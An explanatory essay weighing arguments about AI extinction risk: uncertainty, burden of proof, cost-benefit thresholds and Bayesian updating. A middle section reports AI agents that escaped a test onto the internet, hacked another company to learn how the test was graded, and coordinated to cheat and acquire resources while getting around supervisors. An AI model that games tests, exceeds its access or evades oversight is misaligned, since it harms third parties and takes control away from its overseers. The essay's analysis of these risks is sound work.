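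Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He thinks Cowen made the mistake of reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but few people would find that reassuring.

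Alexander considers two ways to argue from uncertainty to safety. One is to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, converts or uranium, and give each a 1 percent chance, including killing everyone. But dividing the harmless possibilities more finely would then make the aliens look safer. The other is to assume that a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander says doctors did this early in the coronavirus outbreak, when they told people there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, although nobody had studied the question yet.

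Cowen's essay also argues that the calm, slow-changing world of recent decades is ending with or without AI, so holding back would not keep people safe, and that AI could help with other threats to humanity. Alexander's objection counts against the claim that every scenario is unlikely, but not against this argument. A reply in the forum thread *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that engineers can predict that a reactor design may melt down, even though nobody can predict the long-term effects of nuclear power.

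The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as even odds. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50 percent chance. This rule is harmless for nonsense words but gives implausible results for real dangers. Someone who gave even odds to extinction by AI, by a pandemic and by an asteroid, and treated the three as independent, would put humanity's chance of survival at 12.5 percent. They would also have to give the same odds to extinction by 2050 and by 2100, which implies no chance of extinction between those years. Nobody is completely ignorant about AI, and Alexander's own estimate of 33 percent doesn't come from this rule.

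### Who has to prove what

In a podcast interview announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on these people, because they are the ones asking governments to restrict what others may do.

The law professor Matthew Tokson objects in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have long acted on risks they could not calculate, including pandemics and climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but Tokson says this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he favors "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst possible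 outcome is least bad.

Maximin still requires probabilities. Somebody has to decide which risks are nontrivial, and restricting AI could also have bad outcomes if Cowen is right that AI could prevent other disasters.

Tokson also argues that the estimates have a basis, because the danger can be divided into parts that have precedents. Computers already outperform people in many narrow fields, existing AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, and people have driven many less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it also multiplies the errors. If each of three estimates could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

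Much of this dispute comes from treating belief and policy as one question. Anyone can estimate the probability of catastrophe, and a skeptic who says 0.01 percent needs to give reasons just as much as someone who says 20 percent. For a policy, the evidence required depends on the cost. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and count each of eight billion lives as worth $1 million. If the rule costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. If it costs $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, the risk must be above 1.25 percent. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 percent could therefore still agree on the cheaper rule. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such calculations can justify almost anything once the stakes are large enough, which is a good reason to ask whether a rule would reduce the risk by as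 much as its supporters say.

### What would take AI out of the technology class

The claim that AI differs from earlier technology in the causes that matter is partly testable. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. It depends on AI systems that, unlike steam engines or telephones, pursue goals that conflict with people's, improve themselves, and become able to defeat any attempt to stop them.

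The best-supported claim is that AI can act in ways its developers didn't intend. Kapoor and Narayanan report that in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how the test was graded. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. An ordinary machine can malfunction, but it doesn't plan how to get around the people supervising it. Still, the agents seem to have been pursuing a good result on a test that people had given them, which falls well short of having a lasting goal of their own that conflicts with human survival.

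The evidence on self-improvement is growing but disputed. The philosopher Dan Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, summarizes it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, but has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The earlier rate is about a threefold increase per year, while doubling every three and a half months is about an elevenfold increase. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself.

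The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, and that companies are relying on an idea about self-improvement that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age was a better objection before anyone could measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Narayanan has a stronger objection. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but these companies still need programmers and have increased their output only moderately. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research too, and thinks this will help keep them in control. But he also says that people could lose that control if self-improvement were fully automated, and that regulation would be better aimed at fully automated self-improvement than at computing power. In 2025, he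 and Kapoor said that self-improvement was not a crux for them.

AI outmatches its overseers in some fields but not yet in general. It has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan note that the agents in the 2026 incidents were bad at hiding their tracks, and that known security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The overseers failed mainly because they were not careful enough. That is only partly reassuring, since Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes at OpenAI to May, and the company did not publicly explain them until the end of July.

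Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that can test this point. They expect AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, argues that some of their predictions on these subjects have already failed or soon will.

### From 0.1 percent to 10 percent

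Williams starts his case for skepticism with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A likelihood ratio shows how strong that evidence must be. Suppose someone begins with a 0.1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, which is odds of 1 to 999. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. To raise the probability from 0.1 to 10 percent, the evidence must be 999/9, or 111, times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it will not.

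If evidence that would appear in 90 percent of doomed worlds is to raise a skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 10 percent, it can appear in only about 0.8 percent of safe ones. She must therefore have thought beforehand that there was less than a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Learning that AI agents misbehaved in tests can't move her that far if she always expected them to.

The incidents of 2026 do not seem very surprising, since new products often fail in testing and many worlds that avoid catastrophe would still have careless companies. If such incidents occur in nearly every world that ends in catastrophe and in half of those that avoid it, they raise the estimated probability of catastrophe only to about 0.2 percent. If they occur in a tenth of the worlds that avoid it, the estimate rises to about 1 percent.

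Several pieces of evidence together could raise the estimate further. Unintended behavior, self-improvement and superhuman ability are not independent evidence, because the same advances in AI models produced all three. If the first has a likelihood ratio of 5 and each of the others adds only a factor of 2, the combined ratio is 20 and the estimate rises to about 2 percent. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 125, enough to raise the estimate above 10 percent.

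The result also depends on how she arrived at 0.1 percent. Suppose she gave a 1 percent chance that AI is more like a new species than an invention, and put the risk of extinction at 10 percent if it is and almost zero if it isn't. Proof that AI is more like a new species would then raise her estimate only to 10 percent. To go higher, she would need evidence about how an encounter with such a species is likely to end.
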